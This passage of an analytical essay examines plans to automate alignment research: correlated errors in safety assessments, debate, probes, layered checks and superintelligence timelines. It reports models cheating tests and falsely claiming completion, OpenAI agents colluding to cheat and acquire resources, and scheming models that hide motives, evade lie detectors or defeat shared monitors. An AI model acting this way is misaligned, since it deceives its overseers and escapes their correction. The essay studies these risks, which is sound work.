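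The models did worse without a clear measure of success, which alignment researchers rarely have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The models were also worse than the experts at telling an improvement from chance. In the strongest human runs, the expert first measured how much results varied between identical experiments, then ignored gains smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. In a safety assessment, this habit could lead to a lucky result being mistaken for evidence that a model is safe.

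Choosing between problems seems to be harder for models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly for 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, and nearly all the others were statistically close to chance. People agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time, but the team had selected pairs in which the two proposals received clearly different scores and people felt confident after a discussion. Before any discussion or selection, human agreement was only 53 per cent, so it is unclear how much a model should be penalised for disagreeing.

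Studies outside AI safety have had mixed results. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better political economy studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI proposals with the work that research communities went on to publish, and found that the models matched the broad directions better than the concrete approaches. Models score well on that test by predicting what researchers will do, which may not be what they should do.

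Leike plays down the problem because decisions based on taste take up only a small part of an alignment researcher's time. That is a good reason to expect automation to save researchers a lot of time, but a weaker reason to expect good research, since a decision made in an afternoon can determine the topic of the next year's experiments.

### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model even if the agents become good researchers and none of them sabotages the work. They describe a chain in which each generation of agents, working with people, studies the next. The work on each generation ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming. This could be a safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. If the new model will study its own successor, the assessment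 also has to cover whether its research can be evaluated well enough.

If the agents found no solution, developers would know and could stop. The danger is that the agents and their reviewers will wrongly believe they have succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways this could happen.

Output-level errors are mistakes in individual studies. No study can safely test whether a very capable model would cause a disaster, so studies measure something else, such as honesty in a conversation, and somebody has to judge how relevant that is to the risk of disaster. If that judgment is wrong, a study's conclusion about a model's safety can be wrong even when its code and statistics are correct.

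Aggregation-level errors occur when each study is sound but people combine the results wrongly. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is scheming, and researchers run ten studies to test for it. Each study would detect a scheming model half the time and would never give a false alarm. If the studies are independent and none detects scheming, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 9,200.

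Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that all ten studies rely on the same false assumption, in which case they would clear any model. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 1.1 per cent, roughly a hundred times higher. Another hundred studies relying on that assumption would barely reduce that chance. Banks made a similar mistake before 2008 by treating the risks of different mortgages as more independent than they were.

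Human researchers make both kinds of errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI's errors would be harder to spot:

- Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it, and a reviewer might not think to check.
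- Copies of a model share weights and training data, so their mistakes resemble each other more than those of separate human researchers.
- Agents can produce far more research than people, so an assessment may rest on a huge number of results with hidden connections between them.
- A solution for superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

Current models already show some of the underlying behaviour. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29 per cent of the time. People can catch many such errors now, but the concern is harder tasks, where they can't.

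In most sciences, later work corrects mistakes of judgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that an ether carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes, because a false assessment could lead directly to a dangerous model being deployed.

A company could avoid some false confidence by giving AI-written research less weight, but it would lose much of the speed that made automation attractive.

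### Leike's replies and what the trials test

Responding to similar objections, Leike agrees that correlated mistakes are a real worry, but expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time while AI does more of the work. When people notice that agents share a mistake, they can change the agents' instructions. Leike also thinks that most small judgement calls in research don't matter much, and that developers can train an AI researcher of human ability on data from human researchers, then leave it the problem of going far beyond that level. Even so, Leike considers poor performance on fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weak points.

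The trials support the reply about correlated mistakes when people can see what is going wrong. In April, agents that started without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas and reached less than three times the human score. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point mostly solved this. In August, 98 per cent of the methods for sycophancy still used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Several copies of Claude are clearly worse than several independent researchers at catching each other's mistakes. The people running the trials could see this convergence because they could sort the methods into categories, but they would have more trouble noticing an assumption they shared with the agents.

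The trials mainly tested whether AI can raise a score that people have chosen, and it clearly can. They did not test the judgements that go into an overall safety assessment, such as whether results on a model with 4 billion parameters apply to a superintelligence, or whether reducing ten known failures makes a model safe to deploy. Chen and colleagues say their findings may not generalise to research that is hard to supervise.

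The gaming reported in April is some evidence about undetected errors. People found the tricks, but they had the correct answers and were looking for problems. Some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on the harder questions that the researchers had held back to test whether methods generalised. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets. This should help when somebody knows the right answers for the new data, but nobody knows them for the hard part of alignment.

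Anthropic hopes that work on the crisp problem will help with fuzzy ones. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train agents to judge research that people can't score reliably. The mixed results on code and the failed test on Sonnet 4 suggest that the April methods are not yet general enough.

Bowkis and colleagues propose more direct tests. One would give agents research problems that people have solved since the agents' training data ended, so that the judges know the answers but the agents don't. In another, one team would instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team, with AI assistance, would try to find them. These tests would still use problems that people can solve, but they would at least measure how well AI and its reviewers make the relevant judgements.

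### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can already rely on AI research that they can't follow. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes it as almost unreadable for people. On November 21, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had confirmed it.

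Researchers would like something close to this for the several-hundred-page research plan that nobody can evaluate. They would need to understand what the theorem states and trust the checker, but would not need to follow the argument.

AI can also help with the mathematics of alignment. Kearns and Roth, who study machine learning theory, report in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (2026) that AI tools can write rigorous proofs from a high-level sketch. Proving theorems about debate and value learning is similar work. AI might have found the error in the first version of prover-estimator debate sooner than people did. It could also search for protocols with weaker assumptions, or prove that none exist.

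But a proof-checker only confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. The theorem about prover-estimator debate, for example, assumes stable arguments and nearly optimal debaters. Lean can't determine whether training has produced such debaters, or whether arguments about alignment are stable. Likewise, it can check a theorem about a Boltzmann-rational person, but not whether any real person is Boltzmann-rational. Researchers have to answer those questions with experiments, and better theorem-proving does much less to speed up experiments.

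Commentators disagree about whether the Riemann proof is good news for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods should make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", including improving AI. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, considers it lucky that superhuman research ability arrived before broad autonomy in the real world. That order helps if people can use the ability for alignment before they have to trust AI with much else. Yudkowsky's point suggests that the ability will be most useful for the parts of alignment research whose results can be definitely tested, and that capability research has more such parts.

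The Riemann hypothesis is also easier to state than alignment. It is a claim about numbers, and mathematicians agree on exactly what it means. There is no agreed formal statement of what it means for a model to do what people intend. A theorem about one particular model's weights could avoid assumptions about what training had produced, since the weights are known numbers. It would still need a definition of the behaviour to rule out and of the situations the model might face.

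An AI searching for provable safety claims could easily end up with definitions that make the proof easy but leave out what matters. Reviewers would have to check for this, but a few pages of definitions should be much easier to examine than the whole research plan. That is a good reason to use AI for formal alignment work, even though deciding whether the definitions are right remains a fuzzy task.

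## Whether the three programmes add up to a solution

AI agents could make rapid progress on all three programmes without the combined results being enough to align a superintelligence. According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help only for the next few generations of models, and thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of working after that.

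The chance that the three programmes solve alignment depends on whether all of them are needed. Suppose each has an even chance of working, independently of the others. If any one of them would be enough, the chance of success is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 per cent. If all three have to work, because each supplies something the others lack, it is 0.5³, or about 13 per cent.

### What each programme needs from the others

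Scalable oversight, formal value learning and interpretability look more like parts of one solution than like three separate solutions.

| Programme | What it would have to deliver for ASI | What it needs from the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Reliable verdicts on work that no person can evaluate, even after long training against the judge | From value learning, a standard for the judge to apply. From interpretability, evidence that the AIs are not colluding or waiting for a chance to misbehave |
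| Formal value learning | A goal that stays right in situations nobody has lived through, or an AI that keeps accepting correction while its goal is wrong | From oversight, human decisions that still carry information. From interpretability, a way to see which goal training has produced |
| Interpretability | A way to recognise dangerous motives, including unfamiliar ones, and a limit on what the unexplained part of the network could do | From oversight, supervision of the AI agents that read the activations. From value learning, a definition of which motives are dangerous |
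| None of the three | A tested account of how training carries over to new situations, a decision about whose intentions count and how much risk is acceptable, and developers who will stop when a check fails | – |

These dependencies are circular. Debate is safe only if the debaters aren't colluding. Interpretability might show whether they are, but the AI agents that read the activations would also need supervision, perhaps through debate. Developers could start with models simple enough for people to check and use each partial success to improve the next step. Engels and colleagues' calculations suggest that this works only if the overseers keep a substantial advantage at every step.

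Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of what debate needs in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They argue that debate would solve outer alignment if developers also had good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and exploration guarantees, meaning some assurance that training will find the best strategies even if a model holds back. Prover-estimator debate partly solves the problem of obfuscated arguments, for stable arguments. Inner alignment then needs continued training during use. The sketch covers inner alignment only for low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is a disaster, so it does not cover handing an AI the job of aligning the next model.

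The combination Irving hopes will work includes only one of the three programmes, scalable oversight. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects success, if it comes, from scalable oversight, a better understanding of how models learn, and work on personas "fitting each other's holes". A persona is a cluster of traits that tend to go together, which models pick up from human writing. Changing one trait can therefore change others. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code without disclosing it, the model also began to praise dictators. OpenAI has reported that training a model on some good behaviour also made it behave better elsewhere. If developers could preserve a good cluster as a model grew more capable, they might get the good traits they can't check along with the ones they can. Irving warns that heavy training can disrupt these clusters, and that a superintelligence's traits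 can't be organised exactly as a human-level model's are.

This work addresses the gap in the table's last row, which Hubinger also wants to fill. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* calls the eventual task "one-shotting alignment". Developers would need a training setup they trusted in advance, because they couldn't reliably evaluate the resulting model. Hubinger expects the best evidence for such a setup to come from model organisms, models that researchers give a known flaw so they can tell whether a remedy works.

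### Three accounts of the hard part

Leike and Hubinger think alignment becomes hard when people can no longer evaluate what a model does. In late 2025 Hubinger thought that models had not reached that point, and that the evidence so far was therefore mostly about easy versions of the problem. In early 2024 Hubinger had given a 5 to 10 per cent chance that pre-training alone would produce a catastrophic problem, but lowered this to 1 to 5 per cent after much larger models showed little sign of one.

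Hubinger's highest estimate in 2024, 20 to 25 per cent, was for reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. Developers had done too little of this training to test the estimate. A model has to gather money and influence to do well at such tasks. If it also acquires long-term goals of its own, it has a reason to behave well during training, because it would then receive high rewards and training would leave those goals unchanged.

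Irving expects a more abrupt change, a "phase shift" between human-level and superhuman systems. As the interviewer Tom Reed summarises this view, existing experiments stop being informative just when models surpass their supervisors. In debate, for example, today's models can argue for only a few turns before their accuracy decays, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. Superintelligent debaters presumably could too, so current experiments reveal little about how their debates would go.

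Irving also thinks that developers can recover from capability failures more easily than from alignment failures. He recalls that while DeepMind was developing AlphaGo, a version trained against itself would sometimes reach an apparently superhuman rating and then lose badly to a person. The developers noticed, changed something and tried again. A capability failure produces a weak model, which somebody eventually finds doesn't work, but an alignment failure could produce a strong model that takes over. If each happened in a fifth of generations, developers would lose one generation in five to capability failures, while a single alignment failure could leave them unable to try again.

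Yudkowsky's account centres on this lack of a second try. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argued that developers have to succeed on the first critical attempt, meaning the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. They can practise on weaker systems, but those systems never face a real choice about whether to try to overpower humans, because they couldn't succeed. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives another reason to expect that this practice won't carry over. He describes a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly generalise very widely, its alignment does not generalise as well, and many of the properties that kept it aligned break.

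These accounts are compatible, but they imply different work. If the problem is that people lose the ability to evaluate, better evaluation postpones it. If the regime changes, developers also need some way to study the new regime before they enter it. If the first critical attempt can't be repeated, developers should not make it without very high confidence. Bensinger and colleagues, who include Yudkowsky and Soares, draw that last conclusion. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, and they call for an aggressive policy response.

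### Irving's case for theory

Irving describes three ways to learn about superintelligence in advance. Developers can train models as close to it as possible, which is mainly what AI companies do. They can design small experiments that reproduce an obstacle they expect to meet later. Or they can write a mathematical model of a superintelligent system and work out which methods would succeed on it. He thinks the companies do hardly any of the third, because they have learned from decades of machine learning that trying things works. His organisation, Resolution, is meant to fill this gap.

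He would like, for example, a very simple model of today's training, in which a system learns first from human text and then repeatedly from data it has generated itself. Such a model should reproduce effects researchers have already seen. In one, a language model trained to like owls generates lists of numbers, and a second language model trained on those numbers also comes to like owls. If the theory explained this, researchers could use it to predict which training methods preserve good traits and which destroy them.

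Theorists might not need to understand every detail of a neural network. Engineers have a good theory of steel beams that leaves out the particles inside atoms, and Irving hopes that alignment has useful theories at a similarly coarse level. He also expects AI to speed up theory more than experiments, since a computer can check a proof. A proof that some method fails would be valuable too, because developers could stop using it or slow down.

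Researchers would have to calibrate the simple model against current systems, though, and Irving thinks the regime those systems belong to is about to end. A theory that explains why traits spread should extrapolate better than a trend line, but it could still omit whatever changes when systems become superhuman. Irving says that nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting with superintelligent heuristics, that any oversight method in use would work, and he describes Resolution's projects as long shots that widen the range of things people are trying.

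### The case for second chances

Some researchers think this discussion overstates the problem. The AI researcher Quintin Pope told the podcast host Liron Shapira that alignment "has been basically solved". Pope has also criticised the sharp left turn, which its proponents often support by comparing AI training with human evolution. He argues that human abilities took off when people began passing knowledge from one generation to the next, and that evolution was too slow to shape how they used it. He thinks developers are in a better position because their training acts directly on nearly everything a model learns.

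Dario Amodei has long held a milder version of this optimism, in which developers train a model on good behaviour, make it bigger, and find that the good behaviour generalises. Irving recalls sketching this idea with him at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Most evidence since then fits it. Hubinger worries about future systems but considers most current models pretty well aligned.

If progress is smooth, developers should see small failures before large ones. A model inclined to seize power would presumably be caught in a minor attempt first. The break-ins of 2026 roughly fit this pattern, since later models did much better on similar tests and nothing irreversible happened.

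But developers did not always notice quickly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents began breaking loose inside the company in May, but the company did not disclose this until the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that it had been much worse than the first announcements implied. A delay of weeks is tolerable when the agents can't do lasting damage, but if they can, it might leave no second chance.

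Harm can also rise suddenly even when ability grows smoothly. Suppose a model would have a 1 per cent chance of succeeding if it tried to take over, and its slightly more capable successor would have a 60 per cent chance. If both wanted power and understood their odds, the first would wait and the second would act, even though their goals were the same. Developers could have studied those goals in the first model, but only by looking for a motive that had not yet shown in its behaviour.

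Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gives a reason to doubt that such a model would arise. Developers train on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month, which is too short for taking over the world to improve a model's results, so training never rewards it. Irving thinks this confuses the length of a plan with the length of its steps. A model that can write a plan and carry out each step in a week can pursue a goal that takes years. This seems right about what a model could do, though Shah's argument still gives some reason to think that ordinary training won't directly teach it to have such a goal.

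The crux is therefore whether dangerous motives become visible before models can act on them successfully. Current models are reassuring here because they misbehave clumsily and often explain in writing what they are doing. Hubinger doubts this will last. He argues that a weak model is bad at imitating a real superintelligence, so training favours simpler characters, and the model's bad behaviour resembles that of robots in fiction. A more capable model could play the superintelligent character well, and an evil version of that character would hide its intentions. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil reached a similar point in November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says one of their cruxes is how much it matters that current AIs are mostly pretty nice.

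### Yudkowsky and Irving

Yudkowsky and Irving debated these questions for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. They began by taking turns to state a belief the other might reject, and the listener showed how strongly he disagreed by how high he raised his hand. Yudkowsky's first belief was that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of current institutions or anything much like them, and Irving raised his hand high. In gustaf's transcript, they then discuss Resolution's plans and, at length, scalable oversight.

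The two agree on more than their show of hands suggested. Irving, too, had told 80,000 Hours in June that developers may not get another try. His plan for oversight has models supervise models in a setup designed to shrink errors. He pictures training as a landscape with basins. A model that is good enough when it begins to shape its own training signal stays in a good basin, and its successors move closer to what people want. If it starts too far away, it slides into a bad one. Some training methods may have no good basin.

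Irving therefore doesn't need anyone to specify exactly what a superintelligence should want, which he thinks nobody will manage in time. He concedes that "we're not going to make it" if alignment does require that much precision.

Yudkowsky argues that no such basin exists, or at least that it is too narrow to hit. In *AGI Ruin* he observed that the world corrects false beliefs, because a system that misunderstands its environment fails at its tasks. Training therefore pulls very different systems towards the same competence. Nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal, because a system that wants slightly the wrong thing can be just as competent and has no reason of its own to want the right thing. Soares similarly describes a system sliding into a well of capabilities with no matching well for alignment.

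They also differ over whether competing AIs would keep each other honest. Irving illustrates the hope with Robert Moses, the New York official who drafted bills containing clauses that gave him power. Legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills. An equally skilled rival who read the drafts could have pointed out the clauses before the vote. In the running example of the research plan, the second AI would be this rival.

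*AGI Ruin* contains two objections to schemes of this kind. One is the familiar problem that a system trained on people's ratings learns the raters' systematic errors. The other is that sufficiently capable AIs set against each other may cooperate instead. For example, one might keep quiet about a problem in the other's proposal in exchange for something it wants.

The first objection applies to every method in which people make the final decision, and no theorem about debate resolves it. The second depends on how the debaters are trained. A debater in a zero-sum game loses reward whenever it lets a false claim pass, so collusion has to come from goals that training has failed to remove. Irving's colleagues assume that debaters start training without such goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe groups of OpenAI agents coordinating against their developers' wishes in the summer of 2026 to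 cheat on tasks and acquire resources. The episode is some evidence that AI agents can collude, but those agents were not opponents in a debate, so it doesn't show that collusion would survive an incentive to betray one's partner.

Researchers could study the disagreement about basins experimentally. Irving suggests training a small model many times from different points in its training, saving perhaps a thousand versions, and mapping where training branches towards good or bad behaviour. The results would favour Irving's view if small disturbances early in training usually faded, and Yudkowsky's if they usually grew. The experiments on personas show that both good and bad traits can spread, which suggests that basins of some kind exist in current models. They don't show how wide the good basin is, or whether it lasts once a model is no longer imitating people.

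### A probe that corrects a weak teacher

One method that AI agents found in Anthropic's April trial shows how programmes can be combined. It used the strong model's internal activity to select which of the weak teacher's judgements about pairs of chatbot answers to trust, and recovered 93% of the performance gap.

The method, which Wen and colleagues set out in code, first gives the strong model every pair of answers in both orders. It then uses a probe to search the model's activations for a distinction that picks out the same answer in either order, as a judgement of quality should. This search needs no labels, but it doesn't establish which side of the distinction means "better", so the method chooses the side that agrees with the weak teacher on most examples.

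It then gives each example a weight:

- If the probe and the teacher agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidence levels.
- If they disagree, it is the lower of the two, multiplied by a small number.

Suppose the probe is 90 per cent confident in answer A and the teacher is 60 per cent confident in its own answer. If the teacher also chose A, the weight is 0.9. If the teacher chose B and the small number is 0.05, the weight is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The strong model would therefore train on the first example about thirty times as often as the second. After this training, the method makes small random changes to the model and moves it towards those that make its judgements more confident and more consistent between the two orders. It repeats the whole procedure 16 times and combines the results.

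Neither source of information could have done this alone, because the teacher was often wrong and the probe couldn't identify which answers were good. The method lacks what formal value learning is meant to supply. A model that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and could be completely confident. If the teacher also tended to prefer longer answers, the teacher and the probe would agree, and the method would strengthen their shared mistake. Here the researchers could detect this because they had correct labels. For superhuman research plans, the clearest distinction inside the model might be whether people would approve a plan, and people's ratings would match that distinction.

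### Training on the signal that is supposed to be a check

Using interpretability in training creates another problem, because it can leave developers unable to measure how much dishonesty remains. Suppose a model gives 1,000 dishonest answers, a probe detects 900 of them, and developers train the model until the probe detects none. If training removed exactly the answers that the probe could detect, the model would still give 100 dishonest answers, a tenth as many as before, and the probe would miss all of them.

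It could also turn out worse. Yudkowsky pointed out in *AGI Ruin* that training against a detector of bad thoughts favours both fewer bad thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave used a lie detector to help label a language model's answers during training, then measured whether the model had become honest or had learned to fool the detector. Under a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates new answers during training, some models learned to evade the detector and deceived in more than 85 per cent of cases. Models trained this way became honest if the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or if training kept the model close to its original behaviour. When models learned from a fixed set of answers instead, deception stayed below 25 per cent with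 realistic detectors.

The red team in the sandbagging game misled probes on purpose, but training can also make a model harder to interpret by accident. Irving mentions work by David Africa at the UK AI Security Institute in which training a model to be consistent made its written reasoning less legible. In a separate paper, a lighter form of training avoided this.

These findings suggest that the amount of pressure training puts on the probe's signal matters more than whether developers use the signal at all. The agents' method applies little pressure, because it reads the probe before training to choose examples and never rewards the strong model for changing the probe's readings. Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for every answer a probe scores highly applies heavy pressure, and building superintelligence will probably require a great deal of reinforcement learning.

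Hubinger wants to use interpretability to monitor models during training and to create feedback loops. This is reasonable, because a probe can't make a model safer if researchers never act on its results. They could train on one probe and keep another in reserve, but two probes built from the same examples probably share many blind spots. And if developers retrain the model whenever the reserve probe flags a problem, and release the first version that passes, they are also selecting for models that evade that probe, only more slowly.

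### Whether the layers fail together

Perhaps no single method has to be very good. *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of a discussion between Yudkowsky and three others, reports that the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg thinks layered defences might make AI approximately safe. AI companies plan on something similar when they combine character training, oversight and monitoring.

Suppose a company applies three checks to each research plan: a debate, a probe and an audit of the model's behaviour. Each misses 10 per cent of dangerous plans. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that 5 per cent of dangerous plans have some feature that defeats every check. To miss 10 per cent overall, each check must then miss about 5.3 per cent of the remaining plans. The share that gets past all three is

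0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5 per cent, fifty times as many as before. Each check looks exactly as good as it did in the first case.

| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with a shared cause in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

When the checks share a cause of failure, the third and fourth add almost no protection. Reducing the shared cause from 5 per cent of cases to 1 per cent would help far more, cutting the share missed by three checks to about 1.1 per cent. In 2025, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai compared seven alignment techniques across seven kinds of failure. They noted that if all the techniques failed under exactly the same conditions, using several would give no extra protection.

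The three programmes seem likely to share several causes of failure. If a plan relied on concepts that no person has, the human judging a debate could not assess it, the people or agents labelling the model's features could not label those concepts correctly, and nobody could say whether the plan served human interests. A model that recognised that it was being tested could behave well in the audit and argue honestly in the debate. If the checkers are copies of the model they check, they may all overlook the same mistake. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* claims that every approach to alignment runs into one common obstacle. If that is true, the 5 per cent figure is much too low.

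Other failures are probably independent of each other. An obfuscated argument can defeat a debate even when both models are honest, but it doesn't help a deceptive model hide its intentions from a probe. Training a probe on the wrong examples doesn't make a judge easier to fool. An unstable argument fails the test of how much it depends on each step, regardless of whether people accept its conclusion. Developers will therefore probably gain more by adding a check that relies on a different assumption than by adding a second probe.

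Even independent checks offer less protection when a model searches for a way past them. If a harmful plan has a 0.1 per cent chance of passing all three checks, a model that submits one such plan will almost certainly be caught. If it makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent. Training resembles such a search because it keeps whatever behaviour passes the checks. A company can limit this risk by investigating every alarm instead of asking for another plan, if it can accept the delay.

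Companies could measure some of the overlap now. Suppose researchers plant 200 different flaws in a set of models and apply three checks, each of which misses 20. If the misses were independent, the expected number of flaws missed by all three would be about 0.2, so in most experiments at least one check would catch each flaw. If all three missed the same ten, developers would know the misses had a shared cause and could examine those ten cases to find it. Publishing only each check's success rate would conceal this overlap. But researchers can plant only flaws they understand, so the experiment can't include plans that are dangerous for reasons no person would recognise. All three checks seem most likely to fail together on those plans.

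## How much time there is and how much is needed

Finding checks that fail for different reasons takes a long time, and developers may build superintelligence first. Forecasters have published many estimates of when superintelligence will arrive, but hardly any of when alignment will be solved.

### When superintelligence might arrive

In an interview with Patel in November 2026, Christiano gave one of the shortest forecasts, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, assuming developers don't slow down. He was referring to AI that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same period closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers rush ahead.

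Irving told Reed in June that he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years, though it might take 10 to 20. He is most uncertain about whether models will remain much better at crisp tasks than at fuzzy ones, but he thinks people overstate the importance of this possible bottleneck.

In a discussion in late November, Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50 per cent, and Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at 10 to 20 per cent. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, until the systems are more competent than any human expert. The two disagree mainly about what better AI can do with a fixed supply of chips and data. If it can keep finding much more efficient ways to use that supply, companies might get ten years of progress in six months. Erdil said the evidence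 doesn't justify much confidence in this. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects remaining weaknesses, such as models' need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly afterwards.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported much later dates, but for a different milestone. The institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events).

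| Forecaster | When | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything, if nobody slows down | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Irving | June 2026 | Superintelligence | 2–3 years, possibly 10–20 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | The same | 10–20% before 2029 |
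| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
| AI experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if it happens this century |

An ASI would almost certainly meet the panels' milestone, so anyone who expects that milestone around 2050 should expect ASI no earlier. The panels therefore disagree with Christiano at least as much as the dates suggest. They answered before most of the AI results of 2026.

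### Whether progress is speeding up

OpenAI published unusually direct evidence on November 22. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p, and the published figure is the average over many tokens.

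METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the data two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a new model gives to the correct token used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent.

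This could be an early sign of an intelligence explosion, but there is a more ordinary explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier. OpenAI's progress in between came mostly from post-training and models that reason at length. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of ordinary human research at once. The unusually flat period before February would then account for much of the sevenfold ratio, and the current rate might not last. Mowshowitz also mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this.

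The evidence about Anthropic is broader but harder to check. A METR team spent 11 weeks there, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

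Here too, a one-off change may explain part of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Replying to METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced such models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If Anthropic was just later to adopt the same technique, each company has sped up once, and there is no reason to expect that technique to double the rate again.

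Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind credited the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. A few weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in recent gains, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Both statements could be true if AI's help only offset the growing difficulty of further improvements, or if the effect appeared mostly after October.

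OpenAI's own figures are also mixed. In mid-August its researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But Fortune (2026) reports that agents still needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours, and that researchers delegated very little high-level planning to them.

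AI is probably speeding up research at the leading companies, but nobody has measured the effect well. Even a doubling would be far short of an explosion such as ten years of progress in six months, which would require twenty times the old pace. But METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people, less than a year away.

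### What past forecasts got wrong

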